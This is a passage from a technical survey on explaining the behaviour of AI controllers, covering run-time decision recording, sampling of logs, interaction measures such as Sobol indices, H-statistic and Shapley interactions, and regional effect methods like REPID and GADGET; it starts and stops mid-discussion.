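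The written explanation can also leave out what matters to the person who asked. One test question was about the simulation of opposite pump behaviour described earlier, which eased the initial movement in tank 1 at the expense of tank 2. In a sample answer, the Explainer wrote instead that the opposite action amplifies the initial movement and destabilises both tanks, so a reader would not learn about the trade-off. The plots come from fixed functions and are reproducible, so a user should check the text against them.

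TalkToAgent covers the first three questions in the table. Kim and colleagues leave the fourth to future work, so the system can't yet explain, for example, what would happen if the controller pursued only one part of the reward. It also has no tool for finding the cause of a failure. Each answer covers one moment or a short interval, so it does not describe the policy across the problem space. The Coder also rejects requests for standard industrial controllers, which a process engineer might most want to use for comparison. Kim and colleagues wrote the test questions and judged the explanations themselves, and they report no test with plant operators.

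Boggess, Kraus and Feng answer "When", "Why Not" and "What" questions about agents that act without central control (*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*). "When" questions are useful for systems whose behaviour depends on context, because the answer is a set of conditions. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues have a language model query a simulator repeatedly, for example to find out what happens if an agent acts differently or is absent. This suits users who don't know at the start which alternative to ask about, but the answers are only as good as the simulator.

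### Recording the system at run time

Nobody can rerun a decision from a state that the system did not record. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, offer a framework for deciding what to keep. It adapts the loop of self-adaptive software and has four steps:

1. Monitor: collect sensor data and the history of commands, and possibly also user interactions and earlier explanations.
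2. Analyse: detect that someone needs an explanation, either because they ask or because the behaviour is unusual, as when the controller issues contradictory commands.
3. Build: find possible causes with an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions.
4. Explain: put the result into a form that suits the recipient.

In one example, a car has to wait at roadworks although its own lane looks free. A controller at the site has refused it entry because another car is coming through and an emergency vehicle, which has priority, has registered on the far side. If the driver asks why the emergency vehicle is registered, the system has to search its past states for the event that registered it, because a record of the present state alone would not contain that event.

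The explanation model for this car can be a tree of possible causes, each with a condition to check and a sentence to display. Such a tree is easy to add to an existing system, but it covers only events that its designers foresaw. The alternative is a set of executable rules, each with an explanation attached. The system could also run these rules forward to answer questions such as when the car will be allowed to pass. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022), a later paper on the framework, argues that building explanations at run time makes most sense for systems that depend heavily on context, because nobody can list in advance every situation that will need explaining.

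The framework is more useful as a checklist than as finished technology. Beyer and colleagues counted only 24 of their 105 studies as strictly about self-explanation. On their scale from 0 to 5, no working system exceeded level 2, at which a system recognises that its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unasked. They place the design of Blumreiter and colleagues at level 4 but its implementation well below that. Leue (2025) calls the framework fairly coarse in *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*. He collected 77 requirements from the literature and 21 from the needs of people using a transport management system. The framework's existing requirements did not cover everything those users needed.

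The questions in the table determine what a record of each decision has to contain:

- the time, the version of the policy, and the targets and weights in force
- every input as the controller received it, including false sensor reports
- every output, both as commanded and as carried out
- the alternatives the system considered and their predicted costs, if it calculated any
- the states that followed

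A log of actual altitudes alone would make the drone fleet seem to react late, because the fleet's altitude lags one period behind its commands.

Rejected alternatives are easy to overlook because they leave no trace in the world. Winikoff points out that a log of the modules involved in choosing X may be enough to explain X, whereas "why not Y?" requires knowing how the system could have chosen Y. Either the recorder stores the alternatives or the explainer queries the module again later. Querying later saves storage, but it only works if the engineers have kept the version of the module that made the decision.

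Winikoff also recommends a separate recorder for each component. He imagines a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. The first explanation is that another car was close behind and no other manoeuvre was possible. Further questions reveal that the image software had not recognised the pedestrian as human because packages hid part of the person's body. To discover this, an investigator needs the planner's record to refer to the image software's output. The investigator must also be able to trust the records, so Winikoff suggests separate hardware or encryption to prevent tampering. The developers of the aircraft-style recorder mentioned earlier have tested prototypes on two small robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

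### Sampling the problem space

A log usually contains far more situations than anyone can analyse, and some methods need thousands of runs for each one. The analyst therefore has to choose a sample, and this choice affects every later result.

Drawing each variable separately from its permitted range can produce combinations that never occur. In the simulated water tanks, the lower levels range from 0 to 0.6 and their deviations from target range from −0.6 to 0.6, while the targets always lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If an analyst drew levels and deviations evenly and independently, only a third of the pairs for each tank would correspond to a possible target, and only one sample in nine would do so for both tanks. The other eight would show how the network responds to inputs it never receives.

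It is better to start from states the system has actually encountered. These depend on both the policy and the surroundings, so a log recorded before a software update may not be representative after it. For the same reason, an analyst can learn little from a log of the current policy about an alternative that would lead the system into other states.

Successive records also resemble each other. A run of the tank simulation lasts 8,000 seconds and produces 400 records, but the targets change only every 800 seconds, or nine times after the start. Between changes, the levels are mostly close to their targets and the reward is close to zero, so a random sample would consist mostly of such records. Someone who wants to explain how the controller handles a new target should instead collect whole episodes around the changes, from many runs.

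Analysts need to deliberately collect cases from rare contexts. If a context makes up 2% of the log, 500 random records will contain about 10 cases of it, usually between 4 and 16. If the system makes a serious mistake in one tenth of these situations, there is a 35% chance that ten cases will include no mistakes. Interactions make the problem worse because the analyst has to divide the cases again. If a second, independent condition holds in 10% of records, the sample will contain on average one record in which both apply, and there is a 37% chance that it will contain none.

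The remedy is to sample the rare context separately. Taking 250 records from that context and 250 from the rest of the log gives the analyst 25 times as many relevant cases as a random sample of 500 would, which makes an average within the context about five times as precise. But the combined sample no longer represents normal operation. If the error rate is 10% in the rare context and 1% elsewhere, the combined sample has an error rate of 5.5%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 2% and 98%, gives the correct figure of about 1.2%.

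A log needs about 12,500 records to supply 250 cases of such a context. If the log is shorter, the analyst can create more cases in a simulator or in supervised trials, preferably by starting from recorded states and letting the system reach the context. Contexts that have never occurred don't appear in any log, so the analyst has to learn about them from engineers, operators and accident reports.

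Each sampled record should include all the outputs from the same moment. In the water tanks, for example, the effect of pump 1 on tank 1 can change sign depending on what pump 2 does. In a table that omits pump 2's voltage, this change would look like random noise or a faulty sensor.

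## Measuring which variables act together

Once an analyst has a sample of situations, the next step is to find out which variables interact. The main measures of interaction answer different questions, so they can give different numbers for the same system. A small example shows how they differ:

f = x₁ + x₂ · x₃

Each variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. One can think of f as the speed of a robot's right wheel, relative to its average speed. x₁ is +1 if the robot should go fast and −1 if slowly. x₂ is +1 if an object is on the robot's left and −1 if it is on the right. x₃ is +1 if the robot should approach the object and −1 if it should avoid it. The right wheel runs faster when the robot turns left, which it does to approach an object on its left or avoid one on its right. Neither x₂ nor x₃ alone determines the direction of the turn.

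| Measure | What it measures | x₁ and x₂ | x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol interaction index | The interaction's share of the output's total variance | 0 | 0.5 |
| H-statistic, squared | The share of a pair's joint effect that the two separate effects leave unexplained | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | The extra change in one output from knowing both values together | 0 | +1 or −1 |

### Shares of the variance

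Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, writes the output as a constant plus one part for each variable, one for each pair, and so on:

f = g₀ + Σ g_j(x_j) + Σ g_jk(x_j, x_k) + …

If the variables are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the output. In the example, only the parts x₁ and x₂x₃ are nonzero. Each has a variance of 1, so the output has a variance of 2.

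Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, express these variances as shares of the total. The first-order index S_j covers one variable alone. The interaction index S_jk covers what a pair explains beyond its two members. The total-effect index T_j covers everything that involves a variable:

S_j = Var(E[f | x_j]) / Var(f)

S_jk = Var(E[f | x_j, x_k]) / Var(f) − S_j − S_k

T_j = 1 − Var(E[f | all variables except x_j]) / Var(f)

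Here E[f | x_j] is the average output for a given value of x_j. For a given x₁ this average is x₁, which has a variance of 1, so S₁ is 0.5. For a given x₂ it is always 0, so S₂ is 0, and the same holds for x₃. Together, x₂ and x₃ determine their product, so S₂₃ is 0.5. Someone who knows x₁ and x₃ but not x₂ can predict only the x₁ term of the output, so T₂ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The difference between S₂ and T₂ matters when an analyst wants to shorten a list of variables. Dropping every variable with a first-order index of zero would remove x₂ and x₃, and with them all of the robot's steering. The total-effect index is a safer guide. Milton and Brown (2025) explain in *Sobol' Matrices For Multi-Output Models With Quantified Uncertainty* that a variable can be left out when its total-effect index is close to zero.

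Analysts often estimate the indices with the "pick and freeze" method. They run the system twice, keeping some variables the same and drawing new values for all the others. Over many such pairs of runs, the covariance of the two outputs divided by their variance gives the share of the variance that the fixed variables explain together. This can take 10,000 or more samples for one output, according to Milton and Brown. If each run is slow, analysts can fit a faster statistical model to fewer runs and calculate the indices from that, but any errors in the fitted model can make the indices less accurate.

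The shares describe the system under the conditions of the sample. If the robot approaches the object in 90% of cases instead of half, the object's position alone usually determines the turn. S₂ rises from 0 to 0.32 and S₂₃ falls from 0.5 to 0.18, although the formula for the wheel speed is the same. A report of an interaction's strength should therefore state which situations the sample covered.

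The shares lose their meaning when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose that the robot goes fast exactly when the object is on its left, so that x₂ always equals x₁. The first-order index of x₂ is then 0.5, because knowing x₂ means knowing x₁. Its total-effect index is 0, because x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known. So x₂ seems to explain more by itself than it does when its effects in combination with other variables are also counted. Milton and Brown restrict their method to inputs that vary independently. An analyst with a simulator can meet this condition by sampling each variable independently, but this brings back the impossible combinations described earlier.

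### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, base their measure on the average effect curve. If two variables don't interact, the average effect of setting both is the sum of their separate average effects. The H-statistic measures the departure from this rule:

H²_jk = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²

F_j and F_k are the average effect curves of the two variables, and F_jk is the average effect of setting both. All three are shifted to have a mean of zero. The sums run over the recorded situations. In the example, F₂ and F₃ are zero everywhere and F₂₃ is x₂x₃, so the numerator equals the denominator and H² is 1. For x₁ and x₂, the joint effect is x₁, which F₁ already accounts for, so H² is 0.

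Similar formulas test whether a variable interacts with any other variable, and whether three variables interact beyond their pairwise interactions. For x₂ against all other variables, H² is 0.5. For all three variables together, it is 0, because the only interaction is between x₂ and x₃.

The denominator contains only the effect of the pair, so H can be large for an interaction that hardly matters. If the wheel speed were x₁ + 0.01 · x₂x₃, the interaction would cause about 0.01% of the variance, but H² for x₂ and x₃ would still be 1. When the variables have almost no effect, small errors in a fitted model can also produce a high value. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a test on artificial data in which H missed the true interaction between x₁ and x₂ and was highest for two pairs of variables that had no influence on the output.

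Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole output when only influential interactions are of interest. For x₂ and x₃ in the original example, this gives 0.5, the same as the Sobol index. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) instead drops the denominator and takes the square root of the average numerator, which gives 1 in the original example and 0.01 in the weak version. These values are in the units of the output, so an engineer can judge whether a difference of that size matters for the wheel.

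There is no agreed value at which an interaction counts as strong, and H can exceed 1, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out. This could happen with a system that responds to the squared difference between two altimeter readings. The readings nearly always agree, so their joint effect hardly varies in the log. Their separate average effects vary a great deal, because the method calculates them by combining readings from different moments. The numerator of H is then much larger than the denominator.

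The number of predictions needed to measure the joint effect of a pair of variables grows with the square of the number of records. With 500 records, each pair takes 250,000 predictions. A smaller random sample needs fewer predictions but makes the estimate less stable.

### Shapley interactions

Sobol indices and the H-statistic describe a whole sample. The Shapley interaction index describes one situation. As before, v(S) is the expected output when only the variables in the set S are known. For two variables j and k outside S, the calculation starts from the difference

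Δ_jk(S) = v(S ∪ {j, k}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {k}) + v(S)

This is the change from revealing both variables, minus the changes from revealing each one alone. The index averages it over all sets of other variables:

I_jk = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] · Δ_jk(S)

Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1. For the pair x₂ and x₃, the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the set S is empty and 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 when S contains x₁. Each case has a weight of ½, so the index is 1. The same calculation for x₁ and x₂ gives 0.

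The ordinary Shapley values here are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which don't show that x₂ and x₃ affect the output only together. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents software for several variants of the index whose scores add up to the output's difference from its average. One variant gives 1 to x₁, 0 to x₂, 0 to x₃ and 1 to the pair x₂ and x₃. A reader can see from these four numbers how the system arrived at its output of 2.

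Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, but these words can mislead when explaining a controller. If x₂ is 1 and x₃ is −1, the index is −1, but neither variable is redundant, since the robot needs both to determine that it should turn right. The minus sign only means that the combination lowers the speed of the right wheel. Because the sign changes with the situation, the index averages 0 over the sample, while its absolute value averages 1.

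An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of variables, which means 65,536 evaluations for 16 variables. The software comes with stored results for test cases of up to that size. When variables depend on each other, the analyst also has to choose between the marginal and conditional versions of v, as with the ordinary Shapley value.

### Interactions learned by chance

All three measures describe the model they are applied to. If that model is a neural network or was fitted to a log, it may contain interactions that the data do not support. Friedman and Popescu explain how this happens when variables are strongly correlated. If x₃ nearly copies x₂, a model can represent the curve x₂² almost as well with the product x₂x₃. The model then predicts accurately but contains an interaction that the real process does not have.

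Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, propose a permutation test called PINT to detect such cases. It uses heterogeneity, which is how far a variable's effects in single situations stray from its average effect. The test has five steps:

1. Calculate the heterogeneity of each variable in the original model.
2. Shuffle the target values, the outputs that the model learned to predict, among the records. This breaks their connection to the inputs but keeps the dependence between the inputs.
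3. Train a new model on the shuffled data in the same way as the original.
4. Calculate each variable's heterogeneity in the new model, which can only come from chance and from the dependence between inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 100 times, and keep the variables whose original heterogeneity exceeds about 95% of the shuffled results.

Herbinger and colleagues tried this on data in which x₁ and x₂ interact, x₃ is a noisy copy of x₂, and x₄ has no influence. In 30 repetitions with 300 and with 500 records, PINT never selected x₃ or x₄ and almost always selected x₁ and x₂. The H-statistic was above zero even for x₄, and whether it would have excluded x₃ depended on the threshold.

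The false alarm rate stays below the chosen level, here 5%, if the training method is no more likely to find a false interaction in the real data than in the shuffled data. Herbinger and colleagues consider this condition natural in many cases, because a real effect usually makes the model less likely to learn false ones. The condition can fail if inputs are strongly dependent and the false effect is easier to learn than the true one. PINT selects variables, not pairs, so the analyst still has to find out which of the selected variables interact with each other.

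For their comparison, Friedman and Popescu instead fit a model without interactions, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions, and train the full model on the result. These artificial data keep each variable's separate effect and lose only the interactions. This makes the comparison a closer test of whether variables interact, but it requires a good model without interactions.

Both tests require target values and repeated training, so they suit a component that learned from labelled examples or a model that an analyst has fitted to a log. They don't directly suit the water tank controller, which learned from rewards and has no list of correct voltages to shuffle. An interaction that a controller learned by chance is still part of its behaviour, so an explanation has to include it. If the robot's network had accidentally learned to brake for a certain combination of readings, it would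 brake whenever that combination occurred. The test result would show only that the training data didn't support this interaction.

### Searching among many variables

A system with 20 variables has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets. If evaluating one subset takes a second, evaluating all of them for a single situation takes 12 days.

One solution is to search in stages. Friedman and Popescu first test whether each variable interacts with any of the others, then test pairs among the variables that pass, and then triples. If 5 of 20 variables pass the first stage, only 10 pairs remain to be tested. They tried this on 5,000 artificial records with 100 variables, eight of which influenced the output. Among the variables they examined, the procedure correctly found one three-variable interaction and one two-variable interaction.

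Newer methods rely on sparsity, the observation that only a few of the possible interactions usually matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for language models that hides some of the input words or sentences to see how the output changes. It handles about 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods that list every interaction could handle about 20. SPEX chooses which inputs to hide using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each important interaction then leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. If there are few important interactions, their patterns seldom overlap, and a decoding algorithm can identify the inputs involved.

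SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five inputs among 100, out of about 79 million possible interactions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by a factor of about ten. It uses the fact that important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones. When the researchers removed one input from an important interaction, the remaining set was also among the most important over 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore trains these trees to predict the model's output from the list of hidden inputs, and reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep the accuracy of the full set. Total time fell only by a factor of about three to five, because training the trees also takes time.

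The method can also find the pair x₂ and x₃ in the robot's wheel, even though they matter only together, because it works with hidden and revealed inputs in one situation. If all three variables are 1, revealing x₂ raises the expected speed whenever x₃ is already known, so the trees can use x₂ to predict the speed. When an analyst trains the same trees on the raw values in a log, they may never use x₂, because the average speed is the same for both of its values.

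*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ProxySHAP. It also trains trees on a sample of subsets, but then calculates the trees' interaction indices exactly and much faster. It can correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX, previously the best method for small numbers of runs, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best for large numbers. It works with more than 1,000 variables.

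The correction does not always help, because its random error grows with the number of variables and the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 variables, a limit that many controllers would meet. In many of their tests on tabular data, the explained model also consisted of boosted trees, which may have favoured their method, but the method kept its advantage on neural networks and other models.

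*PolySHAP* (2026) and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) include selected interactions to estimate ordinary Shapley values more accurately. They still produce one score per variable. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* uses ProxySPEX to select the interactions. *TT-FSI* (2026) speeds up the calculation of Faithful Shapley Interactions, a variant that approximates the output as closely as possible using interactions up to a chosen size.

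None of these experiments involved a controller acting in a loop. Language models offer a standard way to hide a word, but a controller always needs some value for inputs such as altitude or water level. The analyst has to fill in values from the log, and a poor choice can create impossible combinations that produce spurious interactions. It is also unknown whether interactions in control policies are as sparse as those in language models.

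### Several outputs

When a system has several outputs, an analyst can begin by applying a measure to each one. This is not enough if the outputs compensate for each other. The robot's left wheel slows down when the right one speeds up for a turn, so its speed is

g = x₁ − x₂ · x₃

The Sobol indices of the two wheels are identical. For each wheel, x₁ explains half of the variance and the interaction of x₂ and x₃ explains the other half. But the average of the two speeds, which determines how fast the robot moves forward, is x₁, and half of their difference, which determines how it turns, is x₂x₃. We cannot learn this from the two separate analyses, because the indices do not show whether the wheels respond in the same direction.

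Milton and Brown extend the Sobol indices to cover the links between outputs. Their Sobol matrix has the usual indices on its diagonal, and the other entries divide the correlation between two outputs among the inputs. The wheel speeds are related, but their correlation is 0 because two contributions cancel. The matrix shows +0.5 from x₁, which moves both wheels in the same direction, and −0.5 from the interaction of x₂ and x₃, which moves them in opposite directions.

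*Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (Gamboa, Janon and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example with two outputs, X₁ cos X₂ and X₁ sin X₂, which can be read as a vehicle's eastward and northward speeds. The vehicle's total speed X₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and its direction X₂ is uniformly distributed between east and north. For each output, total speed alone explains about 52% of the variance and direction alone about 36%. But direction does not affect total speed, because turning north raises the northward speed while lowering the eastward speed. The correlation between the outputs is only 0.073, the sum of 0.517 from total speed, −0.333 from direction and −0.111 from their interaction.

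Gamboa and colleagues propose a single index for all outputs together. It adds up the variance that an input explains in each output and divides the total by the sum of the outputs' variances. The index is convenient for ranking inputs when there are many outputs, but it doesn't reveal compensation. In the vehicle example it again gives 52% and 36%. The index also depends on units. Converting one output from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so that output dominates the result. Outputs with different units therefore need a common scale first.

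Applying the measure to the combined quantity the listener cares about is often most useful. Analyzing detection and destruction separately for the drone fleet would show that countermeasures strongly influence both. But countermeasures lower both probabilities by the same factor, so in any segment with a threat in range, they do not give the fleet more detections for the same risk. If the combined quantity is a utility function, the result also depends on the function's weights, and the analyst should repeat the calculation with other plausible weights.

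The same approach works for one output measured at different times. An analyst of the water tanks could treat the level after one minute and the level after an hour as two outputs. If a pump's voltage contributed negatively to the correlation between them, that would show that the voltage moves the level one way at first and the other way later. The relative gain array could not show this, because it describes the plant only after it has settled.

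## Dividing the problem space into regions where effects are steady

Interaction measures show which variables act together, but not how. An engineer may learn that urgency and crowding interact in the delivery robot without learning whether the robot speeds up or slows down for an urgent delivery in a crowded corridor. Regional effect methods answer this question by looking for regions in which a variable has nearly the same effect everywhere.

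Suppose the robot receives an urgency rating with each delivery. In clear corridors, which make up 75% of its states, one more unit of urgency raises its speed by 0.8. In crowded corridors, the other 25%, it lowers the speed by 0.4, because a collision would delay the delivery more than driving slowly does. The average effect is

0.75 · 0.8 + 0.25 · (−0.4) = +0.5

The effect is +0.5 in none of the robot's states, and in crowded corridors even the sign is wrong. Heterogeneity, measured as the variance of the effects, is

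0.75 · (0.8 − 0.5)² + 0.25 · (−0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.27

The square root of the heterogeneity, about 0.52, is the typical distance between the effect in a single state and the average effect, and it is larger than the average itself. If the engineer splits the states by crowding, heterogeneity falls to zero in both regions, and +0.8 and −0.4 completely describe the effect of urgency.

### The procedure

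In practice, the analyst knows neither the effects nor the right split in advance, and an effect is usually a curve, not a single slope. The search then has seven steps:

1. Run the system on a sample of recorded situations as for an average effect curve, but keep the separate curve of each situation instead of averaging them.
2. Subtract from each curve its own mean.
3. Calculate the heterogeneity, which is the average squared distance between these curves and their mean curve.
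4. For every other variable and every possible threshold, divide the situations in two and calculate the heterogeneity of each part. Average the two results, weighted by the number of situations.
5. Keep the split with the lowest result.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 within each part until the gain is small or a part contains too few situations.
7. Report one average curve per region, with the region's conditions, the number of situations in it and the heterogeneity that remains.

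If hᵢ(z) is the curve of situation i after step 2, and h̄(z) is the mean of these curves in region R, the heterogeneity of the region is

H(R) = average over z and over all i in R of [hᵢ(z) − h̄(z)]²

Step 2 removes differences between the curves that don't depend on the variable of interest. For example, a robot with a full battery may drive faster by the same amount at every level of urgency, which moves its curve up without changing the shape. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) proved in *REPID* that after this subtraction, the remaining differences come only from interactions with the variable of interest.

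Step 4 compares good splits with poor ones. Suppose that the robot's corridors are crowded in 40% of daytime states and 10% of night-time states, and that it spends equal time in each period. Splitting on time of day lowers heterogeneity only from 0.27 to about 0.24, because both halves still mix clear and crowded corridors. If the robot splits on the number of people in a corridor, the threshold matters. If the threshold is so low that a third of all states count as crowded, and a quarter of those are actually clear, a heterogeneity of 0.09 remains.

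With 500 situations and 20 values of the variable, step 1 takes 10,000 runs of the system. The search needs no further runs because it only regroups existing curves.

The search is greedy: it chooses the best single split at each step, so it can miss an interaction among three variables. If the effect of x₁ is +1 when x₂ and x₃ have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ, and all sign combinations are equally common, splitting on either x₂ or x₃ alone gains nothing. Each half still contains both effects in equal numbers, so the search stops with one region, although splitting on one variable and then the other would remove all the heterogeneity. If an interaction test has already identified such a group of variables, the analyst should try these splits together.

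### Regions for one variable or for several

REPID applies the procedure to one variable at a time. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio tried it on 500 artificial records in which the slope of x₂ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on x₁ and x₃. Again, no record had the average slope of 4. REPID first split on x₃, which removed 83.5% of the heterogeneity in a model fitted to the data. It then split both halves on x₁, which removed another 14% and recovered the four regions in the data.

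Regions usually leave more unexplained on real data. The same researchers trained a model on records of 891 Titanic passengers to predict who survived, and examined how age affected the prediction. The average curve falls until about age 20 and then flattens. After splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation, the regional curves differ widely. The predicted chance of survival for men in the middle and lower classes drops steeply from birth to the age of 20 to 30. For women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare, the predicted chance is high at every age. The splits removed 64% of the heterogeneity in the effect of age, leaving about a third within the regions.

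REPID finds separate regions for each variable. To understand what the robot does in one corridor, a reader may therefore have to look up one region for urgency, another for battery level and a third for distance. GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues developed next, finds one set of regions for several variables by adding up their heterogeneities before comparing splits. If the heterogeneity of all these variables reaches zero in a region, their joint effect there is the sum of their separate curves. However, every split applies to all the variables, including those whose effects were already steady.

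Shared regions suit an operator who asks how the robot behaves in crowded corridors. An engineer investigating one variable will usually get fewer, clearer curves from REPID.

The procedure above sets a variable to every value in every situation, which may create combinations that never occur. GADGET can instead use accumulated local effects, which make only small changes around the recorded value and add up the resulting effects. Herbinger and colleagues compared the two methods over 30 repetitions, using a neural network and data in which the effect of x₁ changed sign with x₃. Up to a correlation of 0.7 between x₁ and x₃, GADGET always split on x₃ first with either method. At 0.9, it chose the wrong first variable in 30% of the repetitions with the original procedure and in none with accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects are therefore safer for inputs that depend closely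 on each other, such as the levels and deviations in the water tanks.

A third version uses Shapley values, which give less weight to an interaction the more variables it involves. The search may therefore stop too early unless the analyst recalculates the values after every split. In a test with five true regions, GADGET without recalculation went beyond its first split in about 10% of repetitions, compared with about 90% for the other versions on the same model.

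An average over all defendants can hide differences between groups. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on data about 3,373 criminal defendants to predict whether the commercial program COMPAS would rate their risk of reoffending as high. GADGET split the data into four regions, first by age, at about 32, and then by number of earlier crimes, which removed 86% of the heterogeneity. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. The difference was greater among older defendants with many earlier crimes and among younger defendants with few. The analysis concerns the researchers' own model, so it cannot establish how COMPAS itself works.

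### Deciding which splits to keep

Several of these methods have been tested on the Bike Sharing dataset, which makes them easier to compare. The dataset contains hourly rentals from an American bicycle scheme in 2011 and 2012, along with the weather and the date. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commute. On other days, they have one broad peak around midday. The average curve for the hour of day mixes the two patterns. GADGET split the data once, on whether it was a working day, and removed 88% of the heterogeneity of the two variables under study.

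Lower heterogeneity does not always make a better explanation. The interaction between hour and working day makes the effects of both variables vary, so a method that treats each variable separately will want to split both. The second split then describes the same interaction again. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, present a software package that deals with this by calculating three scores:

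- Importance is how much a variable's average curve moves the output.
- Heterogeneity has the same meaning as before.
- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the system's output that all the reported curves reproduce together.

The first two scores are in the units of the output. For a neural network trained on the bicycle data, the hour of day had an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96, so it was influential but its average curve was unreliable. One curve is enough for a variable with high importance and low heterogeneity, and a reader can ignore a variable that is low on both.

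The program uses the third score to decide which splits to keep. With one average curve per variable, the explanation reproduced 70.3% of the network's variance. Separate curves for the hour of day added 18.7 percentage points, and separate curves for temperature added 1.1, bringing the total to 90.2%. Splitting the working-day variable would have added 5.5 points on its own, but after the split for the hour it would have lowered the total by 4.5 points, so the program rejected it.

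A developer can tell an operator that the curves account for about 90% of the variation in the output. In a comparison that Gkolemis and colleagues updated in July 2026, none of nine other software libraries reported such a figure. But the percentage is an average, so for a robot, the unexplained 10% might be concentrated in the situations just before a collision.

*GRANITE* has a different criterion: it looks for regions in which explanation methods agree. Consider the function

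f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1 and x₄ tends to follow x₃. A method that reports the average effect of x₁ gives zero. A method that counts interactions in full gives 3x₁x₂. In the region where x₂ is 1, both give 3x₁. Methods also disagree about x₄, because conditional scores credit it with what it reveals about x₃, and marginal scores do not. Within a region where x₃ is fixed, x₄ has nothing left to reveal, and the two scores match.

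The first kind of disagreement is the difference between single-situation curves and their average, which REPID and GADGET already minimise. *GRANITE* treats both methods as special cases and adds the disagreement from dependence between inputs. The table shows the disagreement that remained for a boosted-tree model of the bicycle data, measured on records not used in the search for regions.

| Levels of splits | Single-situation curves against their average | Marginal against conditional average curves |
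|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 4% | 11% |

The two columns come from separate searches with different regions, so removing both kinds of disagreement at once may take many more splits. Where methods agree in a region, an analyst no longer has to justify choosing one over another. But agreement does not make a region useful to a listener, since methods can also agree because a region is very small.

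### Regions from clusters

An older method, *VINE* (Britton, 2019), clusters single-situation curves by their slopes and then searches for a simple condition that matches each cluster. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and the conditions may fit the clusters badly. When Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio applied *VINE* with five clusters to their artificial data, some groups still mixed curves of different shapes.

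Amoukou and Brunel cluster situations by which variables matter in them. Their method, R-LOCO, trains one model with all variables and other models that each leave out one variable. For every recorded situation, it measures how much worse the prediction becomes without each variable. It then groups situations with similar results and reports each variable's average importance in each group. Since it needs only recorded inputs and outputs, it also works when nobody can query the system.

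R-LOCO was tested on functions with known answers, including a version of the earlier example in which the sign of x₆ determines which variables matter. Over 50 runs, 97% of the variables that R-LOCO ranked highest were active in that situation, compared with 41% for Shapley values and 53% for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one situation. When the active variables also interacted within each region, the figure was 67% for R-LOCO and 44% for each of the other two methods.

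On real data, Amoukou and Brunel set each method's highest-ranked variables to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost. R-LOCO's choices caused the largest loss on a diabetes dataset. On Californian house prices, they did so for the top three variables, but a rival regional method was slightly better after that.

R-LOCO measures the size of an effect but not its direction. If the robot's corridors were clear half of the time, and urgency raised its speed by 0.6 in clear corridors and lowered it by 0.6 in crowded ones, leaving out either variable would worsen the predictions equally in both contexts, so the clusters could not separate the two. Amoukou and Brunel describe such a case and suggest adding the signed error to the measurements. Each region consists of the situations nearest to a cluster, so the analyst needs a further step, such as a decision tree, to state the regions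 as conditions.

A region can also be defined by an outcome instead of an effect. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which an output falls in a given range and without which it does not.

### Explaining a black box or building the regions in

These methods all describe a finished system from outside, but a model can instead be built out of regional curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents such a model, called CALM. Its prediction is a constant plus one contribution per variable. Each contribution comes from a curve, and simple conditions on the other variables determine which curve applies. In the bicycle data, for example, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

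Training starts with an ordinary black-box model. The program uses this model to find regions for each variable separately, much as REPID does, and keeps only the regions that noticeably improve an approximation of the model. It then fits new curves to the original data and discards the black box.

The researchers compared CALM with three other kinds of model on 24 datasets, and counted a difference only if it exceeded the variation between test runs:

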